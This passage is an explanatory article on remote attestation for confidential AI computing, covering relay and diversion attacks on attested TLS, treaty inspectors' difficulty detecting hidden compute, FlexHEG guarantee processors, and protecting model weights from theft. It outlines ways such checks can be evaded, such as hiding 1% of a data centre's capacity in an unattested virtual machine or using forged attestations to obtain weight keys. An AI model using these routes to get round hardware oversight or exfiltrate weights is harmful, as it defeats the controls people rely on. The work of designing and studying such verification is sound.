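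*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection all failed when tested with ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that the attestation can't cover the keys that encrypt the customer's data because the enclave produces the attestation before those keys exist.

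Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead. The client and the server can then each calculate a number from their session keys, and the chip can include that number in its signed report. An attacker in the middle has separate sessions with the client and the enclave, which produce different numbers, so the client would reject the report.

The severity of the relay attack depends on how easily someone can steal the temporary private key, which should never leave the enclave. Sardar and colleagues say the attack doesn't require physical access. They cite a fault in some AMD processors that could produce predictable random numbers as one possible cause of a key leak, but acknowledge that this doesn't show that any particular attested TLS system is broken. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, only a physical attack could leak the key, and that systems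 resist relay if they bind the attestation to data such as the server's certificate. If so, the relay attack would be a much smaller concern for a customer who trusts the data centre's physical security.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest parts of confidential computing because a flaw in it has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Severity scores are a poor basis for this comparison, because TEE.fail, one of the most damaging attacks on enclaves, has none.

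The affected companies have mostly accepted the findings. Cocos AI, the first to be notified, published a security advisory in March 2026, and Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake in September. The proposed standard was withdrawn in July. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed products from Edgeless Systems and Meta as vulnerable.

Van Lare, who works for the security company Anjuna, replies that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He recommends Anjuna's approach of checking an enclave before giving it a secret that it needs for later connections. He claims this rules out diversion because an impostor couldn't pass the check. However, the diversion attack can use a real enclave running the right software, which would pass. The approach works only if whoever hands out the secret also checks which machine is receiving it.

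*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting the origin of the server's part of the shared key and blocking outgoing data until the client has verified that origin. None of these fixes to the connection shows where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* and Apple's ledger deal with this by having an organisation vouch for its own machines. An auditor who doesn't trust that organisation would have to visit the building and list the machines itself.

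### When governments check each other

Attestation is hardest to rely on when countries use it to verify a treaty limiting AI. Gloria Z examines this case in a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, though the views are not necessarily MIRI's. A country would declare what its data centres are running, and inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations were accurate and complete and that the work followed the rules.

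Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Inspectors can read published software, but they can't easily check that a chip contains only the circuits its maker describes. Letting inspectors into the factory would help, but other countries would then have to trust those inspectors. The manufacturer also creates or certifies the keys that sign attestations, so anyone with access to those keys could produce a valid report for a program that never ran. A government that suspects Intel, AMD or NVIDIA of cooperating with the US government would have little reason to accept their signatures.

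Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let rival countries examine the same plans, although they would still need to confirm that the finished chips matched them. Gloria Z is fairly optimistic about this because companies that sell private AI services also benefit from hardware that customers can check. But Gloria Z also points out that these companies have little commercial reason to protect against a hostile government, which could have physical access to its own data centres and influence over chip makers.

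Even a chip that everyone trusted wouldn't reveal all the work in a data centre. A host could show inspectors one properly attested virtual machine while a second one on the same hardware ran a forbidden model. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, the total would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, after

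10²⁴ / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen computations, or asking a GPU to answer quickly using weights it claims to hold. Gloria Z acknowledges that there is no settled way to set a tight limit on hidden computation. This may be a harder problem than hardware auditability, because better chips can't account for machines that the inspectors don't know about.

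### Guarantee processors

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a 2025 proposal to add a second processor to each AI accelerator. This guarantee processor, whose design would be open to inspection, would monitor the accelerator and enforce agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both.

The main argument for FlexHEG is that its guarantee processor could monitor everything the accelerator does, whereas an enclave attests only to its own contents. The processor could count the operations of every virtual machine, including one hidden from inspectors, and stop the chip at an agreed limit. FlexHEG's enclosure would also address the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. A small, single-purpose processor should be easier to audit than a whole GPU.

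Countries would still need to trust the manufacturers of the guarantee processors and find any accelerators that didn't have one. Gloria Z notes that research on such hardware emphasises how long it would take to introduce. Existing accelerators would need to be replaced, modified or monitored in some other way.

### Keeping a model on a chip

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues considered it especially promising to guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip. Large models no longer fit on one chip. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 GB, so it needs at least four of Google's TPU 8t chips, which have 216 GB of memory each, before counting working memory.

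The guarantee would therefore have to cover a group of chips that check each other's attestations and encrypt the data passing between them. NVIDIA's protected eight-GPU Blackwell servers already provide much of this, and its Rubin racks are meant to extend it to 72 GPUs. But chips fail and services need to add more, so the developer must store an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere and run a system that releases the key to new chips. An attacker who uses a forged attestation to get the key from that system can get the model without breaking into any of the original chips.

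Attestation also can't show that no other copy of the model exists. If the developer trained it on ordinary machines, someone could have copied the weights before they reached the enclave. Ruling this out would require keeping the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, which still slows large training runs considerably. Schnabl and colleagues add that users might be able to extract a model through their prompts, which an enclave doesn't prevent.

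A cruder method is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Gloria Z notes that the capacity of a network cable physically limits how quickly data can move through it. At 10 kilobytes a second, enough for about 2,500 tokens of text, copying the 800 GB model would take about two and a half years. A thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each could finish in under eight months. This limit doesn't depend on the chip maker's keys, but inspectors would have to check every cable and make sure nobody carried out a disk.
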